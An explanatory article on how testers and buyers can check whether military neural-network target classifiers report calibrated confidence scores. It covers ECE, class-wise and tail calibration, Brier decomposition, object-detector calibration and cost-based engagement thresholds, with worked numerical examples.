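# Verifying that military neural network classifiers report calibrated confidence

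## What a classifier's confidence score is and what calibration means

A target classifier is a computer program that takes an image from a military sensor, such as a radar or an infrared camera, and labels the object in it as, for example, a tank, truck or missile launcher. Modern classifiers are usually neural networks, which learn the task from examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. With each label, the network usually gives a confidence score, a number between 0 and 1 that represents the probability that the label is correct. Calibration is the agreement between these scores and how often the labels are correct. In a calibrated classifier, 90 percent of the labels scored 0.9 are correct, as are 60 percent of those scored 0.6, and so on.

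*A survey on how to assess and improve predicted class probabilities* (Silva Filho, Song and colleagues, 2021) traces the idea of calibration, which is older than neural networks, to weather forecasting, where anyone can compare the forecast chance of rain with how often it rained. It is harder for a military buyer to check a vendor's claim that a classifier's scores are calibrated, because the check requires many objects of known identity, and there are very few images of some of the objects that matter most.

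### From pixels to a score

A radar image of a single vehicle might be 128 pixels on a side, which gives the network 16,384 brightness values. The first layer multiplies these values by numbers called weights, adds up the products, applies a simple function to each sum and passes the results to the next layer, which does the same with its own weights. Image networks can have hundreds of millions of these adjustable numbers, according to the Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025). The last layer outputs one raw value for each class the network can assign. These raw values can be negative or positive and have no fixed total.

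A formula called softmax then turns the raw values z₁, z₂, …, zₙ into scores:

score of class k = exp(zₖ) / (exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + … + exp(zₙ))

Suppose the list has three classes and the last layer gives these values:

| Class | Raw value | Exponential | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tank | 4.0 | 54.6 | 0.90 |
| Missile launcher | 1.5 | 4.5 | 0.07 |
| Truck | 0.5 | 1.6 | 0.03 |

The class with the highest score supplies the label, so the operator's screen shows "tank, 0.90".

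Softmax makes the scores look like probabilities, but it guarantees only that each is positive and that they sum to one. Doubling the three raw values raises the tank's score from 0.90 to 0.99, and halving them lowers it to 0.68, but the label is "tank" each time. Only the differences between raw values affect the scores, so subtracting 14 from each, which puts all three well below zero, leaves the tank's score at 0.90. Because the scores must sum to one over the listed classes, an object outside those classes, such as a farm tractor, is still labelled a tank, a launcher or a truck, possibly with a high score.

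There is a decent argument that training should make up for this. Developers usually train a classifier by adjusting its weights to reduce the log loss, a penalty equal, for each training image, to minus the logarithm of the score that the network gave to the correct class. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) notes the standard result that the expected log loss is lowest exactly when the scores equal the true probabilities.

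The word "expected" refers to the whole population of images, but the developer has only a finite sample. Once the network labels nearly all of that sample correctly, further training can still reduce the loss by raising the scores. Raising the score from 0.90 to 0.99 on an image that already has the right label cuts its penalty from about 0.105 to 0.010, without any new information about the vehicle. Guo and colleagues identify this as a way in which networks become overconfident, meaning that their scores are higher than the share of labels that are correct. Training may or may not produce calibrated scores, so someone has to check them.

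### The definition

A classifier is perfectly calibrated if, for every value p between 0 and 1,

P(label correct | score = p) = p

A classifier is calibrated if, among all the labels it gives a score of p, the share that are correct is p. Of 100 detections scored 0.9, about 90 should have the right label. Chance alone makes the count vary, so anything from 84 to 96 would be unremarkable for a perfectly calibrated classifier. A count of 70 would be evidence of overconfidence, and a count of 99 would be evidence of underconfidence, which means the labels are right more often than the scores imply.

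A single detection can't show whether a classifier is calibrated. When a label scored 0.9 turns out wrong, the vendor can fairly reply that one in ten such labels should be wrong. Silva Filho and colleagues make the same point about rain and reproduce a table from 1920 that sorts 123 forecasts by their stated probability. Of the 15 forecasts that put the chance of rain between 40 and 49 percent, 8 were followed by rain, or 53 percent. The forecaster may have slightly underestimated the chance of rain in that range, but with only 15 forecasts the difference may also have been luck.

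The probability in the definition is taken over a population of images and their true labels, so calibration is a property of a classifier on a particular population. The same network, with the same weights, can be calibrated on one collection of images and badly miscalibrated on another. A vendor's claim that "our scores are calibrated" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the population.

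This definition also covers only the winning label. Silva Filho and colleagues warn that it is much weaker than full calibration, which would also require the 0.07 for "launcher" and the 0.03 for "truck" to match observed frequencies. A classifier can pass the weaker test on all objects pooled together while its scores for an uncommon class are far too high, because the common classes make up most of the average.

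Testers cannot verify calibration exactly, because the score can take any value between 0 and 1 and a finite test rarely contains many detections with the same score. Instead, they group detections with similar scores and compare each group's average score with the fraction classified correctly. They usually summarize the differences as the expected calibration error (ECE).

### Calibration is not accuracy

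Accuracy is the share of labels that are correct, whatever their scores. The three networks above, with raw values as given, doubled and halved, would have the same accuracy but different average scores if the same scaling applied to every image. A calibrated classifier's average score equals its accuracy, so at most one of the three can be calibrated. A table of right and wrong labels cannot show which one, if any, is calibrated.

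A calibrated classifier can still be useless. In a district where 95 of every 100 vehicles are trucks and 5 are missile launchers, a program that ignores the image and always reports "truck, 0.95" would be right 95 percent of the time. That matches its score, so the program would be perfectly calibrated, but it would never find a launcher. The Department of Defense guidebook gives a similar example for accuracy, a terrorism model that always predicts no attack and is "99.99999 percent accurate but useless". If that model gave each prediction a score of 0.9999999, it would be calibrated too.

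The opposite problem is easier to fix. A classifier that labels 95 of 100 vehicles correctly, including the launchers, but gives every label a score of 0.6 tells objects apart well but is underconfident. A developer could correct this by recalibration, which adjusts a trained network's scores using data held back for that purpose. Recalibration would not help the program that always reports "truck". A buyer needs separate evidence that a classifier can tell objects apart and that its confidence scores are calibrated.

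Test reports also give a probability of detection, which is easy to mistake for the score. The probability of detection is the share of real launchers that the classifier labels "launcher". The score is an estimate of how likely it is that a launcher is there when the label is "launcher". A classifier can find nearly every launcher and still be wrong most of the times it reports one.

### What happens to the score

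An analyst with several thousand detections to review in one shift will sort them by score and start with the highest. A commander may weigh a detection labelled "launcher, 0.9" against a radio intercept or a second sensor, and will give it more weight than "launcher, 0.6". Software can filter detections without human review by dropping any that score below a fixed threshold. In a targeting system, one such threshold is the engagement threshold, above which a detection may go forward for attack.

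All of these uses treat the score as the probability that the label is correct. If 200 detections each score 0.9, a commander should expect about 20 mistakes among them. If labels with that score are right only 70 percent of the time, there will be about 60 mistakes, and the screen will look the same. The harm from underconfidence is harder to notice, because the analyst never sees a real launcher whose score is too low.

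Silva Filho and colleagues give the textbook rule for setting a threshold between two classes. If a false alarm is four times as bad as a miss, the best cutoff is 4/(4+1), or 0.8. This rule depends on calibration, meaning that about 80 percent of the cases scored 0.8 are in fact positive. Calibrated scores also let a user move the cutoff when the judgment of how bad each error is changes, without collecting new test data.

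A low score can also trigger a fallback. Guo and colleagues describe a self-driving car that relies more on its other sensors when its camera network reports low confidence, and a diagnostic system that passes low-confidence cases to a doctor. A similar rule in a military system gives no protection if the network is wrong and the score is high. The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation of DAF AI-Enabled Systems* (2023), a study for the US Department of the Air Force, discusses the case of a system that mislabels an object absent from its training data, with the label then used in a targeting decision.

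### The data behind a claim

Training data are the example images from which the network learns. Test data are images kept out of training to measure how well it learned. Both need ground truth, the correct label for each image. This is easy to get on a test range, because the testers know which vehicle they parked there. On a battlefield, confirming the label may require another sensor or a visit to the wreck, and often nobody ever confirms it.

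The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which governs operational testing of AI-enabled systems, also distinguishes the ordinary test dataset, which developers and testers share, from an independent test dataset. The independent dataset has no images in common with the developer's data, and testers do not show it to the developer. Good results on it are stronger evidence than good results on the shared dataset, because a vendor can tune a classifier, even unintentionally, to do well on images for which the vendor has seen the results.

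The base rate is the share of a population that belongs to a given class. In the district above, the base rate of launchers is 5 percent. It varies from place to place, so the program that always reports "truck, 0.95" would be badly overconfident at a launcher depot. A rare target is a class of military object with few examples in the available data, perhaps because few such objects exist or because their owner hides them. A class can have a high base rate in one area and still be a rare target, as when a launcher type is common around one base but only thirty images of it are available.

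Dataset shift is a difference between the data used to build or test a model and the data the model encounters in use. A new sensor angle, snow or fresh paint can cause it. In defense documents, "drift" usually means a fall in performance after fielding, and the Department of Defense guidebook lists new missions and the enemy's response to friendly tactics among its causes. The National Academies committee says fielded models will certainly encounter conditions missing from their training data. Confidence scores do not necessarily drop under those conditions. In an Air Force test reported in 2021, an experimental target-recognition program was wrong far more often than its confidence implied.

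### Three things called "confidence"

A test report could use "confidence" with three different meanings in one sentence: "At 95 percent confidence, at least 85 percent of labels with a confidence of 0.9 or more are correct, and operators expressed high confidence in the system."

The 0.9 is the confidence score, which the classifier attaches to a label. The 95 percent is a statistical confidence level, which describes the testers' method. If they repeated the whole test many times and calculated a lower bound the same way each time, about 95 percent of those bounds would be correct. A tester can raise the level to 99 percent by accepting a smaller value for the bound, without any change to the classifier. The operators' confidence is their trust, which is a state of mind.

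Official documents often use "confidence" to mean trust. DoD Manual 5000.101 requires testers to evaluate "the existence of confidence between the user and the DoD system". The National Academies committee prefers "justified confidence", meaning certainty about a system's outputs that rests on direct evidence from design and testing. It worries that users will place too much or too little confidence in AI.

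"Calibrated" is also ambiguous. In the Department of Defense guidebook, an operator's trust is properly calibrated when reliance on the system matches the system's performance. That is a sensible goal, and bad scores would make it harder to reach, but surveying operators does not measure whether the scores are calibrated. A contract that asks only for "calibrated confidence" could mean the operator's trust or the classifier's scores.

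### Who does the testing

The vendor tests first, usually on its own data. According to the National Academies committee, developmental testers then check whether the system meets its technical specifications and the terms of the contract. Operational testers test whether representative troops can accomplish a mission with it. *10 U.S.C. § 139* defines operational testing as a field test "under realistic combat conditions". For major programs, another provision of *Title 10* bars the contractor's employees from helping to conduct the test unless they would also help to operate, maintain or support the system in combat.

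For aircraft, developmental testing traditionally ends before operational testing begins. The committee argues that this sequence fails for AI because developers keep retraining the models. Retraining changes a network's weights and therefore its confidence scores, so calibration results from before retraining apply only to the old version.

The Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation sits above the services' own test organizations. The director's office is the independent authority on whether new weapons work, but its reach is limited. *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (Scanlon, 2026) reported that, as of February 2026, the office's oversight list held 15 of roughly 110 active programs on one fast-track acquisition route. *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), from Congress's audit agency, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), found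 that staff cuts in 2025 had left the office with more work than it could handle and without the expertise to oversee some programs.

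## How calibration is measured

A test of a classifier produces a list of detections, each with a label, a confidence score and a record of whether the label was right. Every measure of calibration is calculated from that list. The measures differ in how they group the detections and add up the errors, so the same list can score well on one measure and badly on another. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (Lane, 2025) identifies 82 major measures. Lane works for the defence company QinetiQ, and Britain's defence research laboratory paid for the early part of the review.

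### The reliability diagram

Take an invented test in which a classifier with three classes (tank, launcher, truck) labels 20 vehicles. Sorted by score, the results are:

| Detections | Scores | Label correct? |
|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | 0.45, 0.48, 0.52, 0.55 | no, yes, no, yes |
| 5–8 | 0.63, 0.68, 0.72, 0.77 | no, yes, yes, yes |
| 9–12 | 0.82, 0.84, 0.86, 0.88 | yes, yes, yes, yes |
| 13–16 | 0.91, 0.92, 0.94, 0.95 | yes, yes, no, yes |
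| 17–20 | 0.96, 0.97, 0.98, 0.99 | yes, no, yes, yes |

No two detections have the same score, so the tester sorts them into ranges called bins. The usual choice is bins of equal width. With five bins, each 0.2 wide, the lowest two are empty. For the other three, the tester works out the mean score and the share of labels that were correct:

| Bin | Detections | Mean score | Share correct | Gap |
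|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4–0.6 | 4 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0 |
| 0.6–0.8 | 4 | 0.700 | 0.750 | 0.050 |
| 0.8–1.0 | 12 | 0.918 | 0.833 | 0.085 |

A reliability diagram plots each row as a point, with the mean score on the horizontal axis and the share correct on the vertical axis. The points of a calibrated classifier lie on the diagonal, apart from the effects of chance. A point below the diagonal means overconfidence, and a point above it means underconfidence. Here the first point is on the diagonal, the second is slightly above it and the third is below it.

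Some diagrams place each point at the middle of its bin instead of at the mean score. Silva Filho and colleagues show that this can shift a point sideways by up to half the width of the bin. In the example, this would move the third point from 0.918 to 0.900 and shrink the apparent gap from 0.085 to 0.067. Guo and colleagues point out that the diagram doesn't show how many detections each point represents, so a buyer should ask for the counts.

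### Expected calibration error

The ECE reduces the diagram to one number, the average gap weighted by the number of detections in each bin:

ECE = Σ over bins of (n_b / n) × |share correct in b − mean score in b|

Here n_b is the number of detections in bin b and n is the total. For the 20 vehicles,

ECE = (4/20) × 0 + (4/20) × 0.050 + (12/20) × 0.085 = 0.061

so the scores are off by about 6 percentage points on average. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026) describes ECE as the measure that scientific publications usually report.

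The tester could instead have put an equal number of detections in each bin. Five bins of four are simply the rows of the first table:

| Scores in bin | Mean score | Share correct | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.45–0.55 | 0.500 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 0.63–0.77 | 0.700 | 0.75 | 0.050 |
| 0.82–0.88 | 0.850 | 1.00 | 0.150 |
| 0.91–0.95 | 0.930 | 0.75 | 0.180 |
| 0.96–0.99 | 0.975 | 0.75 | 0.225 |

Now the ECE is 0.121, twice as high, for the same classifier and vehicles. The wide top bin had mixed four detections whose scores were too low with eight whose scores were too high, and the errors partly canceled before the formula took the absolute value. If a contract required only "ECE below 0.10", this classifier would pass with one set of bins and fail with the other.

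Neither number is the true calibration error. Huang, Cao and colleagues (2025) explain in *h-calibration* that many different sets of predictions have zero error under a given choice of bins, with no guarantee that their error is small under another. Based on simulations, Lane prefers equal-count bins to equal-width ones, although equal-count bins can become very wide where scores are sparse. Most researchers use 10, 15 or 20 bins out of habit. This may be reasonable, since Lane cites a study in which an automatic search over 5,000 data points selected 14 bins.

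ECE can also jump when a score crosses the edge of a bin. If detection 8 had scored 0.81 instead of 0.77, the equal-width ECE would have fallen from 0.061 to 0.043. The tester should therefore fix the bins before seeing any results, because otherwise a vendor can try several sets of bins and report the lowest ECE.

### The worst bin and the highest scores

An average can conceal a large error in one range of scores. The maximum calibration error reports only the largest gap:

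MCE = max over bins of |share correct in b − mean score in b|

The maximum error for the 20 vehicles is 0.085 with equal-width bins and 0.225 with equal-count bins. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* recommends this measure for risk-averse uses, which seem to include weapons, but one nearly empty bin can determine the result. In *An Entropic Metric for Measuring Calibration of Machine Learning Models*, Sumler, Devlin and colleagues trained a small network on census records and measured a maximum error of 0.94. Even this was below the limit of 0.9996 that they had set by simulating a calibrated classifier on the same data.

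For targeting, the top of the scale matters most, and a tester can examine it directly. Tail calibration compares the scores above some cutoff t with the results:

Tail error(t) = |share correct among scores above t − mean score above t|

With t = 0.95, only the last four vehicles count. Their mean score is 0.975 and three of the four labels are right, so the tail error is 0.225. This is weak evidence of miscalibration, since a calibrated classifier would make at least one mistake in such a group about one time in ten.

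In a large test, the ECE can be low even when the highest scores are badly calibrated. Suppose 20 of 1,000 detections score above 0.95, with a mean of 0.97, and only 10 of the 20 are right. The tail error is 0.47, a serious error for a system that attacks on high scores, but those detections add only about 0.009 to the ECE.

Thresholded adaptive calibration error excludes only very low scores, although its name suggests a tail measure. Lane reports that its inventors set the threshold at 0.01 to remove the many tiny scores that a classifier gives to unlikely classes. Another variant, ECE@k, measures calibration at the top of the scale, because it uses only the k highest-scoring detections.

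### Errors that cancel between classes

Suppose a classifier makes 100 detections, all with a score of 0.9. It labels fifty of them "tank", a common vehicle, and all fifty are right. It labels the other fifty "launcher", a rare target, and forty are right.

| Label | Detections | Score | Share correct | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tank | 50 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.1 too low |
| Launcher | 50 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.1 too high |
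| All | 100 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 |

A classifier can give every prediction a score of 0.9 and be right 90% of the time overall, even though 0.9 is the wrong score for each individual label. Its expected calibration error (ECE) and maximum calibration error are then both zero, and using more bins doesn't help because every score is the same. If only 80% of its "launcher" labels are correct, an operator who sees "launcher, 0.9" will expect one mistake in ten when the actual rate is two in ten.

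Gupta and Ramdas (2021), in *Top-label calibration and multiclass-to-binary reductions*, argue that the usual check is hard to use for decisions because it ignores which label the classifier gave. Their remedy is to condition on the label. The class-conditional error for label k is an ECE that includes only the detections with that label:

Error for label k = Σ over bins of (n_bk / n_k) × |share correct in b − mean score in b|

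where n_k is the number of detections labelled k, n_bk is the number of those in bin b, and the share and the mean cover only those detections. In the example it is 0.10 for each label.

The pooled result of zero also depended on the test having as many "launcher" labels as "tank" labels. If 95 of the 100 labels had been "tank" and both kinds of label had stayed as reliable as before, 99 would have been right, and the classifier would have looked underconfident overall while still being overconfident about launchers.

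To measure calibration by class, the tester has to group detections by the label the classifier gave, since that is what the operator sees, and not by what the object really was. Suppose 100 detections are labelled "tank" with a confidence of 0.9, and 90 are tanks and 10 are launchers. The confidence is exactly right. If the tester groups the same detections by the real object, however, the labels are 100 percent correct for tanks and 0 percent correct for launchers, which looks like severe miscalibration. This second grouping does show that the classifier is missing launchers, but that is a detection problem rather than a calibration problem.

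Errors can also cancel within a single label, for example if scores are too low for launchers in the open and too high for launchers under nets. Lane describes research in which scores tended to be too high for unusual images and too low for images that resembled many others in the data. If that holds for military imagery, pooled results would hide overconfidence about objects a buyer has few examples of. Separate reliability diagrams for each terrain, sensor angle or type of concealment would reveal this overconfidence, provided the test has enough images of each.

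### The top label, each class and the whole list of scores

The check described so far uses only the winning label's score, but a commander may also care about the launcher score when "launcher" came second. Class-wise calibration checks the score for each class, whether or not it won. For example, 30 percent of all vehicles with a launcher score of 0.3 should be launchers. Silva Filho and colleagues place class-wise calibration between the winning-label check and full calibration, which covers the whole list of scores at once.

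Class-wise ECE computes an error for each of the K classes and takes the average:

ECE for class k = Σ over bins of (n_b / n) × |share of class k in b − mean score for k in b|

Class-wise ECE = (1/K) × Σ over classes of ECE for class k

Averaging across classes can again hide a large error on a rare target. With ten classes, an error of 0.20 for launchers and zero for the rest gives a class-wise ECE of 0.02. Silva Filho and colleagues mention that the worst class's error can be reported instead, and a buyer who cares about one class can ask for the error on that class.

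Calibration error can also be misleadingly small for rare classes, because most of their scores are tiny. Suppose a classifier gives each of 10,000 vehicles a launcher score of 0.001, and 100 of them are launchers. That is ten times the 10 launchers expected from the scores, but the error is only 0.009. Lane lists this dependence on scale among the weaknesses of ECE. The ratio of actual to expected launchers is more informative.

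Passing the class-wise check does not guarantee full calibration. In this invented test of 30 vehicles, each row covers ten vehicles with identical scores:

| Tank score | Launcher score | Truck score | Tanks | Launchers | Trucks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 6 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 6 | 4 | 0 |

The top label is always "tank". It is correct for 10 of the 20 vehicles scored 0.5 and 6 of the 10 scored 0.6, so the top label is calibrated. The launcher and truck scores are also calibrated when each is checked separately. For example, 6 of the 20 vehicles with a launcher score of 0.3 are launchers, as are 4 of the 10 with a score of 0.4. But of the vehicles with a launcher score of 0.3, 20 percent are launchers in the first row and 40 percent in the third. This mismatch shows up only when the check covers each vehicle's full list of scores.

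That check needs an enormous amount of data. If scores come in steps of 0.1, three classes allow 66 lists that sum to one, and ten classes allow 92,378. Most of these lists would never occur in a test. Lane considers binning whole lists impractical, and Huang and colleagues note that smoothing methods need exponentially more data as the number of classes grows.

Thompson and Desai (2026), in *Extending confidence calibration to generalised measures of variation*, compromise by replacing the top score with a summary of the whole list, such as its entropy, which is high when the scores are spread over many classes and low when they concentrate on one. They then compare the predicted spread with the spread that occurred. This uses information that ECE ignores, but many different lists have the same entropy. For instance, swapping the launcher and truck scores leaves it unchanged.

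For a buyer worried about a rare target, it is probably most worthwhile to check each label and also run a class-wise check of that target's score. Full calibration is desirable, but few military test sets could confirm it.

### The Brier score and log loss

Vendors may report a Brier score instead, which needs no bins. For a yes-or-no question such as "is this a launcher?", it is the average squared difference between the score s and the outcome o, which is 1 for a launcher and 0 for anything else:

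Brier score = (1/n) × Σ (s − o)²

A lower Brier score is better. One version sums the squared differences between predicted probabilities and outcomes over all classes, which gives a scale from 0 to 2, so a buyer should ask which version the vendor used.

The score rewards two different things: calibration and discrimination, the ability to tell launchers from other vehicles. *Boldness-Recalibration for Binary Event Predictions* (2023) gives the standard way to separate them, which dates from 1973. Group the vehicles by score, and let s_k be the mean score in group k, o_k the share of launchers in it and o̅ the share of launchers overall. Then

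Brier score = Σ (n_k/n)(s_k − o_k)² − Σ (n_k/n)(o_k − o̅)² + o̅(1 − o̅)

The first term is the calibration error. The second measures discrimination and is large when some groups contain mostly launchers and others almost none. The third depends only on the base rate, so the classifier can't affect it.

As an example, two classifiers score the same 100 vehicles, 20 of which are launchers. Classifier A gives 20 vehicles a launcher score of 0.99, and 18 of them are launchers. It gives the other 80 a score of 0.01, and 2 of them are launchers. Classifier B gives 20 vehicles a score of 0.80, and 16 of them are launchers. It gives the other 80 a score of 0.05, and 4 of them are launchers.

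| | Classifier A | Classifier B |
|---|---|---|
| Calibration error | 0.0018 | 0 |
| Discrimination (subtracted) | 0.1225 | 0.0900 |
| Base-rate term | 0.1600 | 0.1600 |
| Brier score | 0.0393 | 0.0700 |

B is perfectly calibrated. When A identifies a vehicle as a launcher, it reports 99 percent confidence but is right only 90 percent of the time. A still has a much better (lower) Brier score because it is better at telling the vehicles apart. *On misconceptions about the Brier score in binary prediction models* (2025) lists as a common mistake the belief that a low score indicates good calibration.

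Lane notes that the square root of the Brier score is an upper limit on the root-mean-square calibration error. For A, the limit is 0.20 and the actual error is 0.04. The limit is usually too loose to show whether a classifier is well calibrated, because it also includes errors of discrimination.

Comparing Brier scores across test sets is also risky, because the score depends on the base rate. A program that gives every vehicle a score equal to the base rate of launchers, o̅, has a Brier score of o̅(1 − o̅). That is 0.25 if half the vehicles are launchers and 0.0099 if one in a hundred is. A vendor's Brier score of 0.02 would be excellent in the first case and worse than that program's in the second. *Understanding metric-related pitfalls in image analysis validation* (2023) notes that rare events have little effect on the score, so it can favor naive systems when one class is much more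 common than the others.

Log loss, the penalty developers use in training, also combines calibration and discrimination, but it penalizes confident mistakes far more heavily than the Brier score does. On the same vehicles, A has a log loss of 0.194 and B has 0.259, so A still does better. If A's scores had been 0.999 and 0.001, its log loss would have risen to 0.277, worse than B's, while its Brier score would barely have moved, from 0.0393 to 0.0399. Log loss is therefore better at detecting extreme overconfidence, but one wrong entry in the ground truth can dominate the result.

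Splitting the Brier score is the right response to these problems, but it brings back the need for bins, which the Brier score was supposed to avoid. The split above is exact because every vehicle in a group has the same confidence score. Real networks rarely repeat a confidence score, so the tester has to group similar ones together.

### Telling overconfidence from underconfidence

ECE treats a score that is 10 points too high the same as one that is 10 points too low. In a targeting system these have different consequences, so it is useful to know the direction. The simplest approach is to drop the absolute value from the formula:

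Signed error = Σ over bins of (n_b / n) × (share correct in b − mean score in b)

A negative signed error means overconfidence on average. The signed error always equals the overall share correct minus the overall mean score, which for the 20 vehicles is 0.75 − 0.791 = −0.041. The choice of bins therefore doesn't affect it, which makes it hard to manipulate but also crude. When the signed error is much smaller in size than the ECE, scores are too high in some ranges and too low in others.

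Sumler and colleagues propose a measure that copes better with this, the entropic calibration difference. They adapted it from target tracking, where engineers have long worried more about a tracker that is too sure of a target's position than about one that is too cautious. For a yes-or-no question it is

ECD = (1/n) × Σ (s − o) × ln(s / (1 − s))

Here a positive result means overconfidence, the opposite of the sign convention above. The logarithm gives extreme scores more weight and is negative for scores below 0.5, so giving a real launcher a score of 0.01 counts as overconfidence that no launcher was there. The ordinary signed error for classifier A's launcher scores is only −0.006, because its high scores are too high and its low scores are too low, and these errors nearly cancel. Classifier A's ECD is 0.14, and classifier B's is zero.

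In one experiment, Sumler and colleagues trained a small network to predict which customers would leave a phone company. It passed on ECE, scoring 0.035 against a limit of 0.067 that a calibrated classifier might reach by chance, but failed on ECD, scoring 0.042 against a limit of 0.024. The reliability diagram showed some overconfidence in the higher bins. Two standard recalibration methods did not change either result.

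The test is deliberately lenient towards scores that are too low. A network that labelled everyday photographs passed it with an ECE of 0.41, and most of its scores were too low, according to the paper. That might be acceptable for a weapon that attacks only on high scores, but it would be a poor result for a surveillance system that discards detections with low scores.

Signed measures don't solve the cancellation problem. In the example with 50 tanks and 50 launchers, both the signed error and the ECD are zero, because the two labels err by equal amounts in opposite directions at the same score. The tester has to compute both measures separately for each label.

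### Measures without bins

Several newer measures avoid bins. Kernel methods use all the detections to estimate the share correct at a given score, giving more weight to those with similar scores. The estimate changes smoothly, so a score that moves from 0.79 to 0.81 no longer causes a jump. The tester still has to choose how quickly the weights fall off with distance, which matters in much the same way as bin width. Lane describes a version that sets this automatically. *V-ECE* (2026) also avoids bins, but aims for a one-sided bound on the calibration error itself rather than a smoothed version of it.

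The smooth calibration error is the largest average that can result from multiplying each error, o − s, by a weight between −1 and 1. The weight may depend only on the score, and the weights for two scores may differ by no more than the scores do. Hu, Jambulapati and colleagues (2024) found a fast way to calculate it in *Testing Calibration in Nearly-Linear Time*. Lane classes it as a signed measure, but the definition that Hu and colleagues use takes an absolute value, so it can't show the direction of the error.

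The distance to calibration is a more intuitive standard. It is roughly the smallest average change to the scores that would make them perfectly calibrated. The smooth calibration error is always within a constant factor of one version of this distance.

Suppose 50 vehicles have a launcher score of 0.49 and none is a launcher, while another 50 have a score of 0.51 and all are launchers. With a bin edge at 0.50 the ECE is 0.49, and with one bin from 0.4 to 0.6 it is zero. The distance to calibration is at most 0.01, because changing every score to 0.50 would make the classifier calibrated. That is a sensible measure of how far the scores must move, but a small distance doesn't mean that every score can be taken at face value. An analyst who treated 0.51 as roughly even odds would be wrong, because every vehicle with that score is a launcher.

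Cumulative measures are the simplest of the group. The tester sorts the detections by score, keeps a running total of outcome minus score, and divides the largest total, ignoring its sign, by the number of detections. For the 20 vehicles, the total reaches 0.97 after detection 14 and falls to −0.85 after detection 18, so the result is 0.97/20, or 0.049. These measures have no settings to dispute, which Lane considers an advantage for checking compliance with regulations. It would also be an advantage for checking compliance with a contract. However, the result is harder to interpret than a gap in a bin, and it can be small when overconfidence affects only a few detections.

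All of these measures use only scores and outcomes. Like ECE, they give zero for the cancellation example if the tester pools tanks and launchers.

### When the classifier must also find the object

The examples so far used images already cropped to a single vehicle. An object detector searches a whole scene, draws a box around each object it finds, and gives each box a label and a score. *The Box Size Confidence Bias Harms Your Object Detector* (2021) defines a detector's score as calibrated when it matches the probability that the detection is a true positive, so measured calibration depends on how a true positive is defined.

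The usual rule compares the detector's box with the true box, using their intersection over union (IoU):

IoU = area covered by both boxes / area covered by either box

According to *What's in the Black Box?* (2022), a detection typically counts as correct if its class is right, its IoU is at least 0.5 and the object has not already been detected. A second box on the same launcher therefore counts as a mistake, even if its label and position are perfect.

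Suppose the true box is 40 pixels long and 20 wide, and the detector draws a box of the same size but shifted 10 pixels lengthwise. The boxes share 600 pixels and together cover 1,000, so the IoU is 0.6 and the detection counts as correct. If the shift is 14 pixels, the IoU is 0.48 and the detection counts as wrong, even with the same label and score.

Whether a detector is calibrated can depend on the IoU threshold. If 80 of 100 detections scored 0.8 have an IoU above 0.5, but only 60 have an IoU above 0.75, the detector is calibrated at the 0.5 threshold and overconfident by 20 percentage points at 0.75. *Do We Still Need Non-Maximum Suppression?* (2023) uses the same threshold to recalibrate a detector and to evaluate it, so a good result there shows calibration only at that threshold. The appropriate threshold depends on the mission. A box that is off by half a vehicle may be accurate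 enough to show an analyst where to look but too inaccurate for aiming a weapon.

Detectors also produce many boxes with very low scores. Suppose a detector draws 10,000 boxes with scores of 0.01, of which 1 percent are correct, and 100 boxes with scores of 0.9, of which 60 percent are correct. The ECE is only 0.003, even though the detections anyone would act on are overconfident by 30 percentage points. Lane describes two remedies: giving every bin the same weight, or discarding boxes below a minimum score. Either is reasonable, but if a minimum is used, the calibration claim has to state it.

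A detector gives no score to an object it misses. If a scene contains 100 launchers, the detector might report ten, each with a score of 0.9. If nine of those reports are right, its scores are perfectly calibrated, even though it has missed 91 launchers. *A Theoretical and Practical Framework for Evaluating Uncertainty Calibration in Object Detection* (2023) proposes measures that include missed objects. One of them, as Lane explains, treats each miss as a false detection with a score of 1, which raises the error in this example from zero to about 0.90.

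This prevents a detector from scoring well by reporting few detections, but the resulting number no longer indicates how far an operator can trust a displayed confidence score. A detector with an error of 0.90 might be badly overconfident or, as here, calibrated but missing almost every object. It is clearer for a military buyer to require separate results for the calibration of the detections the system reports and for its probability of detection.

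## Calibration at the threshold for engaging a target

The measures above don't depend on how a score is used, but in a targeting system, a calibration error matters only if it puts a detection on the wrong side of the engagement threshold.

### From two costs to a threshold

Let p be the probability that an object is a valid target. A system can go wrong by striking a protected object, at a cost C_wrong, or by sparing a valid target, at a cost C_missed. A strike has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_wrong, because it is a mistake only if the object is protected. Holding fire has an expected cost of p × C_missed. Striking is no worse than holding fire when

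(1 − p) × C_wrong ≤ p × C_missed

which rearranges to

p ≥ C_wrong / (C_wrong + C_missed)

The standard cutoff rule sets the threshold for engaging a target by how bad each kind of error is. If a commander thinks a wrongful strike is 99 times as bad as a missed target, the threshold is 99/(99 + 1), or 0.99.

| Wrongful strike is worse than a missed target by a factor of | Threshold |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 |
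| 9 | 0.90 |
| 19 | 0.95 |
| 99 | 0.99 |
| 999 | 0.999 |

Raising the threshold from 0.95 to 0.99 implies that a wrongful strike is 99 times as harmful as a missed target, rather than 19 times, an increase of about a factor of five. A calibration error of the same size has a similar effect on the number of wrongful strikes. Suppose a system strikes 1,000 objects that each scored 0.99. The commander has accepted about 10 wrongful strikes, but if only 95 percent of the objects are valid targets, there will be 50. Counting a missed target as one unit of harm, those 50 strikes do 4,950 units of harm. Holding fire on all 1,000 objects would have done 950, so the commander would have been better off without the system for these detections.

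The same error of four percentage points would not change the decision in the middle of the scale, where the system holds fire whether an object scores 0.50 or 0.46.

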